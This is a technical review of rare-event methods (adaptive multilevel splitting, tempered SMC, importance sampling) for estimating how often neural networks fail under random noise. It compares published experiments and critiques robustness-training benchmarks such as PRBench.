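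ARC is nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling must find at least one positive example. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random gives that code a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Some probabilities are therefore easy to estimate even when sampling can't feasibly find an example. However, the activations of a trained model may not be random enough for the same reasoning to work, and an extrapolated estimate comes with no example to confirm it. GLD, for instance, would give a positive probability to an output that the model can never produce.

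ARC names two main limits of its tests, which used independent tokens and single-token outputs. A filter could easily block one unwanted token, but ARC is worried about behaviour that involves long texts or actions in the world. ARC also thinks more advanced samplers might have beaten both of its own, and mentions the splitting algorithm of Webb and colleagues and twisted SMC, a sequential method for generated text. In a later study (2026), Parulekar and Liu combined splitting with a fitted distribution of activations.

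## Exchanging estimators and comparing them

All the estimators described so far estimate the same probability, so a user can replace one with another without changing the network or the noise. Comparing them fairly is harder because methods that make the same number of moves can require very different amounts of computation. Two estimates can also agree because both methods missed the same failures.

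### A common interface

Webb and colleagues define the problem by a network, a score and an input model. Each estimator needs only these three things, a limit on calls and its own settings. A run should return an estimate of p, a measure of its uncertainty and the misclassified inputs it found.

The methods differ in how they estimate uncertainty. Plain sampling uses exact binomial bounds, Last Particle uses the Poisson distribution of its step count, and importance sampling uses the spread of its weights. Users of AMLS and tempered SMC usually repeat the whole run and look at how much the estimates vary.

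The misclassified inputs that plain sampling finds are a random sample of the failures. Those from AMLS are approximately a random sample if the particles mix well. Importance sampling draws represent the failures only when combined with their weights. An input that an attack finds proves that a failure exists, but it may be nothing like the failures that random noise causes.

An estimate of zero should come with its reason, since only plain sampling turns a run without failures into a confidence bound on p.

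### The parts of an SMC method

Both AMLS and the tempered method of Tit and colleagues weight or select the particles, copy the survivors, move them and repeat. The table lists four parts that a user can change separately.

| Part | Options | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Hard score levels, or smooth tempered distributions | Gradient moves towards failure need the smooth path |
| Kernel | Random walk, Langevin, Hamiltonian | Must leave the current distribution unchanged |
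| Schedule | Fixed share of survivors, effective sample size, average weight, or values saved from an earlier run | For tempering, the proof of exact unbiasedness needs values fixed in advance |
| Stopping rule | Enough failures, a floor on the estimate, a maximum number of iterations | A floor or a maximum can produce a zero |

The algorithm of Tit and colleagues can also adapt the number of moves, stopping once the particles are only weakly correlated with their starting positions. But in their experiments they always used the full number of moves, so that they could compare methods at known settings.

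A user can also change the score, as long as it still reaches zero exactly when the network fails. Replacing s with s³ would leave a splitting run unchanged, because splitting depends only on how the score ranks the inputs, but it would change the particles' path under tempering, which depends on the size of the score. Using differences between softmax probabilities instead of logits would affect both methods, because it can change the ranking when there are more than two classes. It would also flatten the gradient wherever the network is very confident.

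The choice of score can matter more than the number of particles. For splitting applied to simulated random paths, *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* proves that the expected estimate is p for any score, but its experiments show that the variance differs greatly between scores. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) tested several scores on problems of this kind and found that the variance, scaled so that about 1 is ideal, stayed near 1 when the score was the true probability of reaching the target from each position. That score isn't available for a real network, because computing it would already solve the estimation problem.

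Wang and colleagues replace the score with a learned one. They train an encoder to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, then measure how close it is to the lists for known failures. This requires labelled failures at the start. It can also change the quantity being estimated, because a threshold on the learned score may not exactly separate correct from incorrect answers. On MNIST, their best versions had a mean absolute error 400 to 500 times lower than that of ordinary subset simulation.

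### Access, guarantees and cost

The next table compares complete estimators. For the sequential methods, the last column assumes that the number of moves per particle doesn't increase as p falls, though on a real network it may well have to.

| Estimator | Access to the network | Guarantee | Growth in calls at a fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Outputs | Unbiased, with exact bounds for any number of draws | 1/p |
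| AMLS | Outputs | Converges to p as N grows, under conditions on the score and moves | (log 1/p)² |
| Last Particle | Outputs | Known error distribution for any N, under perfect sampling | (log 1/p)² for an estimate |
| Tempered SMC with gradients | Outputs and gradients | Converges to p as N grows | About log(1/p) on the flat boundary |
| Attack-driven importance sampling | Gradients for most attacks, then outputs | Unbiased, but the error bar can miss whole regions | About √log(1/p) on the flat boundary, plus the attack |
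| Importance sampling with dominating points | All the weights | Asymptotically optimal if the search is complete | Slower than any power of 1/p, plus the search |

The test version of Last Particle that Tit and colleagues introduced in 2021 needs even less computation, but it gives a decision rather than an accurate estimate.

The dominating-point method of Bai and colleagues can rule out missed regions, but only after its search has finished, which is hard to achieve in practice. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a search on an MNIST network with only two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and there were many more.

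### Measuring error and cost

When the true p is known, the simplest measure of accuracy over R runs is the mean relative error,

MRE = (1/R) Σ | p̂_i / p − 1 |.

This measure penalises overestimates much more than underestimates, although underestimates are more dangerous in a safety assessment. An estimate ten times too high adds 9 to the sum, while one ten times too low adds only 0.9. An estimator that always returned zero would have an MRE of exactly 1 and so would score better than a method that is sometimes five times too high.

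Logarithms treat both directions equally. The bias and spread of the log estimate are

mean of log₁₀ p̂_i − log₁₀ p, and the standard deviation of log₁₀ p̂_i.

A bias of −2 on the log10 scale means that estimates are typically about 100 times too low. Even an unbiased estimator has a negative bias on the log scale whenever its estimates vary, because the logarithm reduces the influence of the high estimates that balance the low ones. A single estimate of zero makes the mean of the logarithms minus infinity, so a comparison should also give the median and the share of runs that returned zero.

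Mean absolute error is suitable when the aim is to estimate an average failure rate across a set of images. It depends mostly on the images with the largest p and hardly changes if an estimator reports 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, which is harmless for an average. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that very robust inputs require rare-event methods to avoid large relative errors, although one random draw per image is often accurate enough for an average.

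The number of moves is a poor measure of computation because some moves take more calls to the classifier than others. A random-walk move takes one call. If each gradient counts as two calls, a Langevin move takes two and a Hamiltonian move with L steps takes 2L. Ten Hamiltonian moves with L = 10 therefore take as many calls as 200 random-walk moves. The number of calls doesn't determine running time either, since only some calls can run in parallel.

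Multiplying the calls per run by the relative variance gives a single figure that combines compute and accuracy. At p = 3 × 10⁻⁷, this figure is about 1/p, or 3.3 million, for plain sampling and 390,000 for AMLS with ρ = 0.1, 1,000 moves and perfect mixing. Dividing either figure by the square of the acceptable relative error gives the number of calls required.

Published formulas for the computation required often leave out one of these two factors. Wang and colleagues say subset simulation needs about N × |log₁₀ p| samples, which is 100,000 for p = 10⁻⁵ and N = 20,000, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. But the 100,000 figure includes only about one call per particle at each level. If each particle needs 100 moves to become nearly independent, subset simulation takes about as many calls as plain sampling.

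### Test problems with known answers

The flat boundary is a minimum test, and a method that gets it wrong has a serious fault. Slightly harder problems also have exact answers. The classifier that fails on both sides of the origin tests whether a method finds both failure regions. Another classifier might fail whenever a Gaussian input lies further than R from the origin. Its failures lie in every direction, and its p can be calculated from the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. Small networks are more realistic tests, but a formal verifier can usually show only whether p is zero.

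Testing on a problem with a known answer also exposes programming mistakes that repeated runs can't reveal. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* reports a test of splitting on a one-dimensional random walk with p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers deliberately mishandled ties by replacing a fixed number of particles even when more of them shared the lowest score. The average estimate fell to 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 100 times too low, yet the confidence interval was only about 7% as wide as the estimate.

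Such ties can also occur on networks. A copied particle whose moves are all rejected keeps its parent's score, and low-precision arithmetic can give different inputs equal scores.

### A four-way comparison

In 2023, Tit and colleagues compared four sequential methods. Three used their tempered path in Gaussian space, each with a different kernel (Hamiltonian, Langevin or random-walk). The fourth was AMLS, for which they ran Webb and colleagues' code with ρ = 0.1. They reported computation in calls because their experiments ran on several kinds of graphics card.

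| Problem | Noise per pixel (ε) | True or reference p | Particles | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | None (Gaussian input) | 10⁻⁶ | 32 to 1,024 | 200 |
| Flat boundary | None (Gaussian input) | 10⁻¹² | 64 to 1,024 | 200 |
| MNIST network | 0.18 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 to 1,024 | 100 |
| MNIST network | 0.15 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 32 to 1,024, with an exception for AMLS | 100 |
| MobileNetV2 (ImageNet) | 0.13 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 64 to 512 | 50 |
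| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 64 to 512 | 50 |

On the flat boundary, all four methods made 20 moves per stage. At p = 10⁻⁶, the two gradient methods had lower relative errors for the same number of calls, but the gap disappeared as the number of calls grew. At p = 10⁻¹², they were clearly better even with the largest number of calls, and the random-walk version of tempering did especially badly. Langevin and Hamiltonian moves performed about equally well.

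The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 200 units each. At p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the AMLS estimates were far too low with few moves per level and rose steadily with more, reaching the reference value only at 500 or more. Tit and colleagues write that the Hamiltonian version needed 10 moves, and its estimates were already close with 5. Its estimates also varied much less from run to run than those of AMLS. Langevin moves were slightly more efficient than Hamiltonian ones, which the researchers suggest could mean their automatic choice of L was far from optimal.

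On MobileNetV2, both random-walk methods underestimated p. AMLS with 64 particles and 20 moves had a mean log estimate of minus infinity, so at least one run returned zero. On ResNet18, AMLS returned zero even with large numbers of particles and moves. The two gradient methods made 10 moves per stage on both networks and had lower variances than random-walk tempering for the same number of calls.

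### How far the results go

The comparison between kernels is the most reliable part. The Hamiltonian, Langevin and random-walk versions followed the same path with the same schedule, so the differences between them must come from the moves. The results are good evidence that gradients help on these problems.

The comparison with AMLS is harder to interpret, because AMLS also used hard levels, its own schedule and its own rule for adjusting the step size. It moved particles directly in the box of permitted pixel changes, while the other methods worked in Gaussian space. Slow random moves can't fully explain its estimates of zero on ResNet18, since the random-walk version of tempering gave usable estimates on the same problem. The hard levels or a step size poorly suited to such a small box may be responsible. Running AMLS in Gaussian space with the same random walk would help to separate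 these explanations.

The MNIST runs also used too few particles. For p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the AMLS runs with 200 or more moves used only 8 or 16, so keeping a tenth leaves one or two survivors at each level. AMLS counts the particle that sets the level as a survivor, which pushes the estimate up. With so few particles, this rule would typically make estimates 100 to 1,000 times too high even if sampling were perfect. The apparent agreement at 500 moves could therefore be partly due to this upward bias cancelling a downward bias from slow mixing.

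The reference values for MNIST came from long runs of the Hamiltonian method itself. For the harder case, Tit and colleagues used 4,096 particles, 200 moves and 200 repetitions. All the methods, including those that don't use gradients, approached these values as the number of moves grew, which gives the values some independent support. But if all the methods missed the same group of failures, the reference values would be wrong too.

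Plain sampling could have checked the easier MNIST case. Webb and colleagues made 5 billion plain draws on a similar network in about 20 minutes. At p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, 5 billion draws would produce about 850 failures and an error of 3.4%. The long Hamiltonian runs for the harder case took at least 330 million calls per tempering stage, totalled over the 200 repetitions, so 15 stages would have used about as many calls as this check.

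The network tests also used very few images. The researchers tested each ImageNet network on only one image, with a different image and noise level for each network, so the results don't show which network is more robust or how often AMLS fails on other images. They left out their own Last Particle method, although it also needs only the network's outputs. They also left out importance sampling, which Tit and Furon tested a year later.

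### Why estimates usually come out too low

Tit and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the same heavy upper tail that distorts two-particle runs of Last Particle, but this effect shrinks quickly as N grows. With many particles and a very small p, the ratio of a Last Particle estimate to the true value is approximately

p̂ / p ≈ exp(σZ − σ²/2), where σ² = −log p / N

and Z is a standard normal variable. The mean of this ratio is 1, but its median is exp(−σ²/2). At p = 10⁻¹², the median estimate is a quarter of p with 10 particles and 87% of p with 100. With 1,000 particles it is only about 1% too low. Perfect sampling therefore can't explain errors of several orders of magnitude in runs with hundreds of particles.

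Slow moves can make the estimate too low. After each selection, the copies start where the survivors were. If they barely move, their scores stay close together and the best tenth is only slightly better than the rest. The next level then rises less than it should, but the running estimate still falls by a factor of ten. If a run should take 16 levels and takes 20, its estimate is about 10,000 times too low. This explains why the AMLS estimates on MNIST rose when the particles made more moves.

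More moves don't help if the particles can't reach some of the failures at all. Suppose that failures occur in two regions:

- Region A has a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the score rises steadily towards it.
- Region B has a probability of 10⁻⁷, but the inputs around it have ordinary low scores, so nothing guides a particle there. The moves are too short to jump across.

The true p is 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. A run of AMLS starts with 1,000 random inputs, and the chance that any of them lies in region B is 1,000 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 10,000. In nearly every run, no particle starts there, the particles climb towards region A, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁹.

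In the rare run with one particle in region B, that particle survives the first selection and becomes about ten copies. The second selection turns these into about 100, a tenth of all the particles. Since a tenth of the particles now fail, the run stops and reports 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. The average over all runs is

0.9999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.0001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

which is correct. The typical answer is about 100 times too low, and the rare one is 10,000 times too high.

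A researcher who repeated this run 30 times would have a 0.3% chance of seeing region B in any of them. Otherwise, all the estimates would be close to 10⁻⁹. They would have a spread of about 28% between runs, the idealised value for nine levels, so their average would appear accurate to 5%. If one run did give 10⁻³, it would look like a bug, and a researcher who removed it as an outlier would throw away the only sign of region B.

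*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* reports the same pattern in a real computation. A simulated particle had to cross from one valley to another through an upper or a lower channel. The researchers ran splitting 2 million times with 100 particles per run, using the particle's horizontal position as the score. Only 0.08% of the runs that reached the other valley did so entirely through the upper channel. But those runs had an average estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the runs through the lower channel, and contributed about three quarters of the overall mean.

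When the score was the distance from the starting point instead, the runs divided almost evenly between the channels and gave similar estimates for both. The horizontal score had favoured particles in the lower channel early on, before the advantage of the upper channel became visible. The paper calls the resulting underestimate "apparent bias", because the estimator is unbiased but looks biased over a limited number of runs. The spread between runs was also far too small until one of the rare high estimates appeared.

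### Estimates that are too high

Wang and colleagues' tuned subset simulation produced overestimates on MNIST, but large overestimates are rare for correctly implemented unbiased estimators. A nonnegative estimate with mean p can exceed 20p in at most 5% of runs, because otherwise its mean would be above p. Wang and colleagues use Ville's inequality to extend this bound to the whole run. If no level's estimate is too high on average, the probability that the running estimate ever reaches 20 times the true probability of the current level is at most 5%. This holds even if the user looks at the results before deciding when to stop.

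The limit applies only to overestimates, and region B shows that underestimates have no similar limit. A user can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at least a twentieth of the estimate, but can't use the limit to claim that p is small. So when two unbiased methods give very different answers, the higher one is usually the better guide, provided the user hasn't picked it from a large number of runs.

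### Checking an estimate

**Repeated runs.** A user should report the median, mean and highest estimates, and any zeros. Recording which initial particle each final failure descends from also helps. In one splitting run in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, all 20 final particles came from only two ancestors. Such a run contains much less information than 20 independent particles would. Repetition alone is a very inefficient way to find region B. A 95% chance of finding it takes 30,000 runs, which include 30 million initial draws in total, and plain sampling with those draws alone would find the region just as often.

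Doubling the number of moves until the estimate stops rising is a good test for slow mixing. The AMLS results on MNIST would have failed this test at 20, 50 or 100 moves. The estimate in the two-region example would pass, because no number of short moves takes the particles into region B.

Agreement between estimates from different kernels is better evidence than agreement between runs of one method, because gradient moves and random moves get stuck in different ways. The same is true of estimates from different scores. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* recommends using several scores and continuing until their confidence intervals overlap. In the hardest version of the two-channel problem, the intervals still didn't overlap after 6 million runs, a sign that more were needed.

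**Plain sampling at larger ε.** Increasing ε usually makes failures common enough to count directly, and Webb and colleagues checked AMLS on images this way. The check quickly becomes less relevant as ε shrinks. In the MNIST tests of Tit and colleagues, reducing ε from 0.18 to 0.15 lowered the reference probability by a factor of about 600 million, so a method that is accurate at 0.18 may still miss failures at 0.15. Plain sampling at the original ε is also worthwhile, even when the estimated p is too small for it to measure. In the two-region example, 30 million draws have a 95% chance of showing that an estimate of 10⁻⁹ is far too low.

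If an attack finds a failure in a part of the region that the particles never visited, the splitting estimate may be too low. The failure may also be too isolated to matter, so the next step is to run importance sampling centred on it. If this gives 10⁻⁷ and splitting gave 10⁻⁹, splitting has almost certainly missed failures, because large overestimates are rare. A low result doesn't confirm the splitting estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* compares plain sampling on MNIST with importance sampling centred on 1, 20 and 40 dominating points. The importance sampling intervals were all extremely narrow, but such intervals don't account for failures far from the chosen points.

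**Planted failures.** A user can add a failure region of known probability and see whether the estimator finds it. In Gaussian space, one way is to replace the score s(x) with

s′(x) = max( s(x), c(u·x − τ) ),

where u is a random direction of length 1 and c is a positive number. This makes every input beyond a flat boundary count as a failure. With τ = 5.2, the planted region has a probability of 10⁻⁷. If the original estimate was 10⁻⁹, the new one should be about 10⁻⁷, and an estimator that still reports 10⁻⁹ has missed the planted region.

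A larger c makes the planted region harder to find. With a small c, the new score rises early and guides particles towards the region. With a large c, the score barely rises until a particle is very close, much as with region B. Raising c from one test to the next shows how much guidance an estimator needs, although the network's own failures may be harder to reach than a flat boundary in a random direction.

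## Using the estimates to rate and train models

A violation probability p describes one input, so to rate a whole model, a user has to choose a set of inputs, estimate p at each one and combine the results. The usual summaries are the mean of p, the median of log p, and the share of inputs with p below some threshold t. These summaries can rank two models differently.

### From single inputs to a model

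Suppose that the images in a test set of 1,000 have these rates.

| Number of images | p for each | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 90 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 9 | 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The mean p is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, and 96% of it comes from a single image. The median is 10⁻¹². If retraining raised p from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ for the 900 most robust images, the mean would rise by less than 0.01%, even though the median would rise by a factor of 10,000 and the share of images with p below 10⁻¹⁰ would fall from 90% to zero.

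Plain sampling can measure this mean. About 390 draws per image, or 390,000 calls in total, give an error of 10%, although they reveal almost nothing about the 900 robust images. The choice of images matters more than the number of draws. If images as bad as the worst one turn up once in a thousand, another test set of the same size has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case its mean would be about 23 times lower. It is therefore better to use extra calls on new images than on more draws for the same ones.

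The median and the share below a small threshold t need a separate estimate of p for each image, which requires rare-event methods. If those estimates are accurate, then by Hoeffding's inequality 738 random images are enough to estimate the share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence for any t, whether 10⁻² or 10⁻¹⁵.

Some papers average log p instead of taking its median. This average depends on the floor, the value the estimator substitutes when it finds no failures. If 90% of images hit the floor and the others have an average ln p of −30, a floor of −100 gives an overall average of −93, and a floor of −250 gives −228.

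### A network during provable training

Webb and colleagues used the median to track an MNIST network through training that aims for provable robustness. They first trained the network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 100 with a method by Wong and Kolter. This method calculates an outer limit on the outputs that any input in a box can produce and minimises the worst loss within that limit. The box grew from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.1 over the first 50 epochs of this second stage.

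Webb and colleagues ran AMLS on 50 test images at several points during training, with a probability floor of exp(−250). At ε = 0.1, the network was already mostly robust before the provable training began. At ε = 0.2, the training made failures rarer. At ε = 0.3, robustness started to decline after about 20 epochs, well before the training box had reached its full size. Training on small perturbations therefore helped against perturbations twice as large, but not against perturbations three times as large. They don't explain the decline.

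They also compared the share of images for which AMLS found no failures with the share that Wong and Kolter's method certified. As in the comparison of Last Particle with DeepPoly, the true share of images without failures lies between the two. AMLS can overestimate it because it can estimate zero even when failures exist but are very rare or out of the particles' reach, while Wong and Kolter's method can underestimate it because the outer limit includes some outputs that the box can't produce.

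Lowering the floor can make the upper bound as tight as one likes, as Webb and colleagues write of their method, but only if the particles mix well. The certificate calculation ran out of graphics memory at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, and at ε = 0.1 before epoch 32, so most of the comparison has no lower bound.

### Covering a whole input distribution

Running AMLS on hundreds of inputs takes a long time. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) runs it on a few inputs and uses a faster estimate for the rest. Its method, ACE, estimates the "cumulative robustness function" R(t), the share of inputs with p at or below t. The inputs come from a program that generates handwritten characters, so R(t) describes all the characters the program can generate rather than a fixed test set.

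The cheap estimate treats the score as normally distributed. For small perturbations, the change in the score is roughly a sum of many small contributions from separate pixels, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. ARC's Gaussian Logit Difference used the same idea for language models. ACE then corrects the estimate:

1. Generate N characters. Perturb each one 200 times, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its scores.
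2. Calculate the normal estimate Φ(μ/σ) for each character.
3. Run AMLS on N₀ of the characters.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the AMLS estimate from the logarithm of the normal one.
5. Use the line to predict log p for the remaining characters, with an allowance for error, and calculate R(t) from all the predictions.

When failures are rare, the normal estimate is very sensitive to errors in σ. With μ = −8 and σ = 1.2, the estimate is 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. An error of 5% in σ, which is typical with 200 draws, can raise it about eightfold. Such errors matter less for R(t) than for a single input, because most characters are not close to the threshold.

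Li and colleagues tested ACE on a character classifier and repeated each setting 30 times. The table gives the average R(t), with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Method | Characters | Time | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 100,000 draws each | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | None | None |
| AMLS only | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
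| ACE, AMLS on 20 | 100 | 2,173 s | 95.2% (2.4) | 86.7% (4.4) | 74.0% (6.7) |
| ACE, AMLS on 60 | 800 | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

In about the same running time, ACE covers eleven times as many characters as AMLS alone, and its results vary less between runs. Most of the variation with AMLS alone is what one would expect from picking 70 characters at random.

The smaller spread doesn't prove greater accuracy, because a fitted line can be wrong in the same direction every time. Li and colleagues treat it as proof because they consider all the methods unbiased. But at t = 10⁻¹⁵, the largest ACE runs average 2.9 points below AMLS alone, about three standard errors, so at least one of the two is probably biased. Any error in the AMLS runs used to calibrate ACE also carries over to its estimates. Those runs used only 200 particles and 10 moves per level on 784-pixel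 images, whereas Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 moves for acceptable accuracy on MNIST. If too few moves made the estimates of p too low, as they usually do, the classifier is less robust than the table suggests.

### Testing explanations

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies subset simulation to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. Noise can change the map without changing the predicted class, or change the class without changing the map, in which case the map gives no sign of the error. *SAFARI* counts a map as changed if its correlation with the original is below 0.4, and as preserved if the correlation is above 0.6.

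For a changed map, the score measures how different the two maps are, and it becomes negative if the class changes too. Finding errors with a preserved map takes two stages. The particles first move towards higher ordinary classification scores until they reach misclassified inputs, and then towards inputs with more similar maps. Map similarity alone would be useless at the start because nearly every random input keeps both its class and its map.

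The paper reports that subset simulation needs far fewer samples than plain sampling. For one MNIST event with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, it gives 15,000 samples for subset simulation and 11.3 million for plain sampling at the same error. But the subset simulation figures come to about 2,500 samples per level, which seems to leave out the 250 moves that each particle makes. Counting the moves, subset simulation would take more than 3 million classifier calls, roughly a third of the plain-sampling figure. This correction hardly matters for the rarest event, with a probability near 2 × 10⁻³¹, because about 20 million calls would still replace 4.7 × 10³¹.

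Huang and colleagues also compared ways of training the classifier. The table shows the average ln P over 100 images, with a floor of −100. A value of −23 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰.

| Dataset | Training | Wrong class | Same class, changed map | Wrong class, preserved map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | −24.3 | −3.9 | −31.5 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | −84.2 | −28.7 | −89.1 |
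| CIFAR-10 | Standard | −31.6 | −18.6 | −71.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | −92.6 | −100 | −96.0 |
| CelebA (faces) | Standard | −13.8 | −21.6 | −70.8 |
| CelebA (faces) | Adversarial | −95.1 | −100 | −95.6 |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs that an attack has found, made every kind of failure rarer but lowered ordinary accuracy. The averages are near −100 mostly because nearly all images reached the floor, so they don't show how large the improvement was.

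Huang and colleagues conclude that robust classification and robust explanations are strongly correlated. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. Errors with a preserved map are a subset of all errors, so their probability cannot exceed p, and training that makes p tiny makes it tiny too. The "changed map" column is better evidence because the definitions do not force it to fall when p falls.

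The most stable explanation method depended on the kind of failure. On MNIST, the maps from DeepLift and Integrated Gradients changed least often while the class stayed the same. When the class became wrong but the map was preserved, all the methods did about equally badly, though LRP did slightly better.

### Training on noise or on attacks

The simplest way to train for a low failure rate is to add random noise to each training image. This takes almost no extra computation, but the noise rarely causes a failure. An image with p = 10⁻⁶ would fail on average once in a million epochs.

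A stricter method trains on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. For a random loss L, it equals

min over a of { a + E[ max(0, L − a) ] / ρ }.

The best a is the loss that a share ρ of perturbations exceed. With ρ = 1, CVaR is the average loss, and as ρ falls towards zero it approaches the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that a few rare perturbations account for a disproportionate part of the drop in ordinary performance from adversarial training, so a network should perform better if it isn't required to resist them. The method estimates the tail from about 20 random draws per image, which have only an 18% chance of including any perturbation from the worst 1%.

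*Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AT-PR, which uses attacks instead of random noise. It runs several attacks from different starting points to find misclassified inputs, then trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of failures, because removing a large region should lower p more than removing an isolated point.

### PRBench

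In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compare 13 training methods on seven datasets and ten network designs. The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The failure rates are averages over the images that the network classifies correctly without noise, under uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel. "PGD" is standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent. The attack in the third column is Carlini–Wagner.

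| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Failure rate at 0.03 | Failure rate at 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 2.36% | 52.93% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 0.88% | 29.52% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0% | 1.33% | 31.73% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 49.18% | 0.37% | 5.15% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 0.32% | 4.54% | 160 |

PGD training doesn't use random noise as such, but it lowers the failure rate more than training on noise does, even when the noise-trained networks are tested on the same kind of noise. Under Laplace noise at 0.12, the failure rate is 8.7% after PGD training and 34.8% after training on Laplace noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate methods for lowering the rate may have little practical use.

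This suggestion depends on leaving out the images that each network already gets wrong. The PGD network misclassifies about 1,100 more clean test images than the standard one, and its average excludes these images, which are probably among the hardest. Multiplying clean accuracy by the success rate under noise gives the share of cases in which a network classifies both the clean and the noisy image correctly. At 0.03, this share is 93.3% for noise training, 92.6% for standard training, 86.1% for AT-PR and 83.5% for PGD, so a user who expects only mild noise would do better with noise training. At 0.12, AT-PR has the highest share at 82.4%, followed by PGD at 79.5%, noise training at 66.4% and standard training at 44.6%.

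The same issue affects PRBench's finding that noise training generalises better to new images. For PGD, the reported gap between the success rates on training and test images is 11.4 points at 0.03. If both figures left out misclassified images, the gap couldn't exceed 0.37 points, because the test figure is 99.63%. PRBench probably counted those images as failures when calculating the gap, in which case the gap mainly reflects the ordinary drop in accuracy on new images.

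PRBench uses plain sampling with 100 draws per image, which is accurate enough for the averages but not for low rates at single images. An image with p = 10⁻³ produces no failures in 90% of tests, and the test then can't distinguish it from an image with p = 10⁻¹². The benchmark's shares of images with p at or below 10%, 5% and 1% are R(t) at three large thresholds. Checking a threshold of 10⁻⁶ in the same way would take at least 3 million draws per image.

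Small differences between the averages are uncertain too. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, has a failure rate of 0.45% at 0.03, compared with 0.37% for PGD. The random choice of test images alone could give each figure a standard error of up to 0.07 percentage points, so this result doesn't establish which method is better.

PRBench therefore can't show whether adversarial training makes very rare failures even rarer. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence for that because they used subset simulation, which can measure much lower rates, but they tested far fewer networks.

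### Training on a bound

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues derive a training objective from a bound on p. The bound has a simple explanation. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, is at least ln 2. An average loss of E[L] under random noise therefore allows at most

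p ≤ E[L] / ln 2.

The paper writes its bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel and leave the average loss. The bound is too loose for rare failures because even an average loss of 0.01 only shows that p is below 1.4%.

Improving the bound means reducing the average loss under noise, which is what noise training does. The new method draws its training inputs differently, using Langevin moves to find inputs that are close to the original image and likely to be misclassified. It then gives those with a high loss less weight, as importance sampling would. With enough samples per image and the exact weights, it would give the same result as noise training.

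The practical version uses one sample per image and much weaker weights, because the exact weights would make the network ignore difficult images. At the paper's example setting of 0.001, an input with a loss of 10 gets 99% of the weight of an input with no loss. The method is then close to ordinary adversarial training with a different attack.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it lowered the failure rate at a noise scale of 0.2 to 19.4%, compared with 23.0% for PGD training and 21.8% for AT-PR. At a scale of 0.1, it had almost no advantage over PGD training (4.5% compared with 4.7%). Accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training.

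Zhang and colleagues credit the weights for part of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, removing the weights raised the failure rate at 0.2 from 32.9% to 36.0% with a larger network but made no difference with ResNet-18. If the weights differ by only about 1%, they are unlikely to explain a change of three points in one network and none in the other. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain it, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs.
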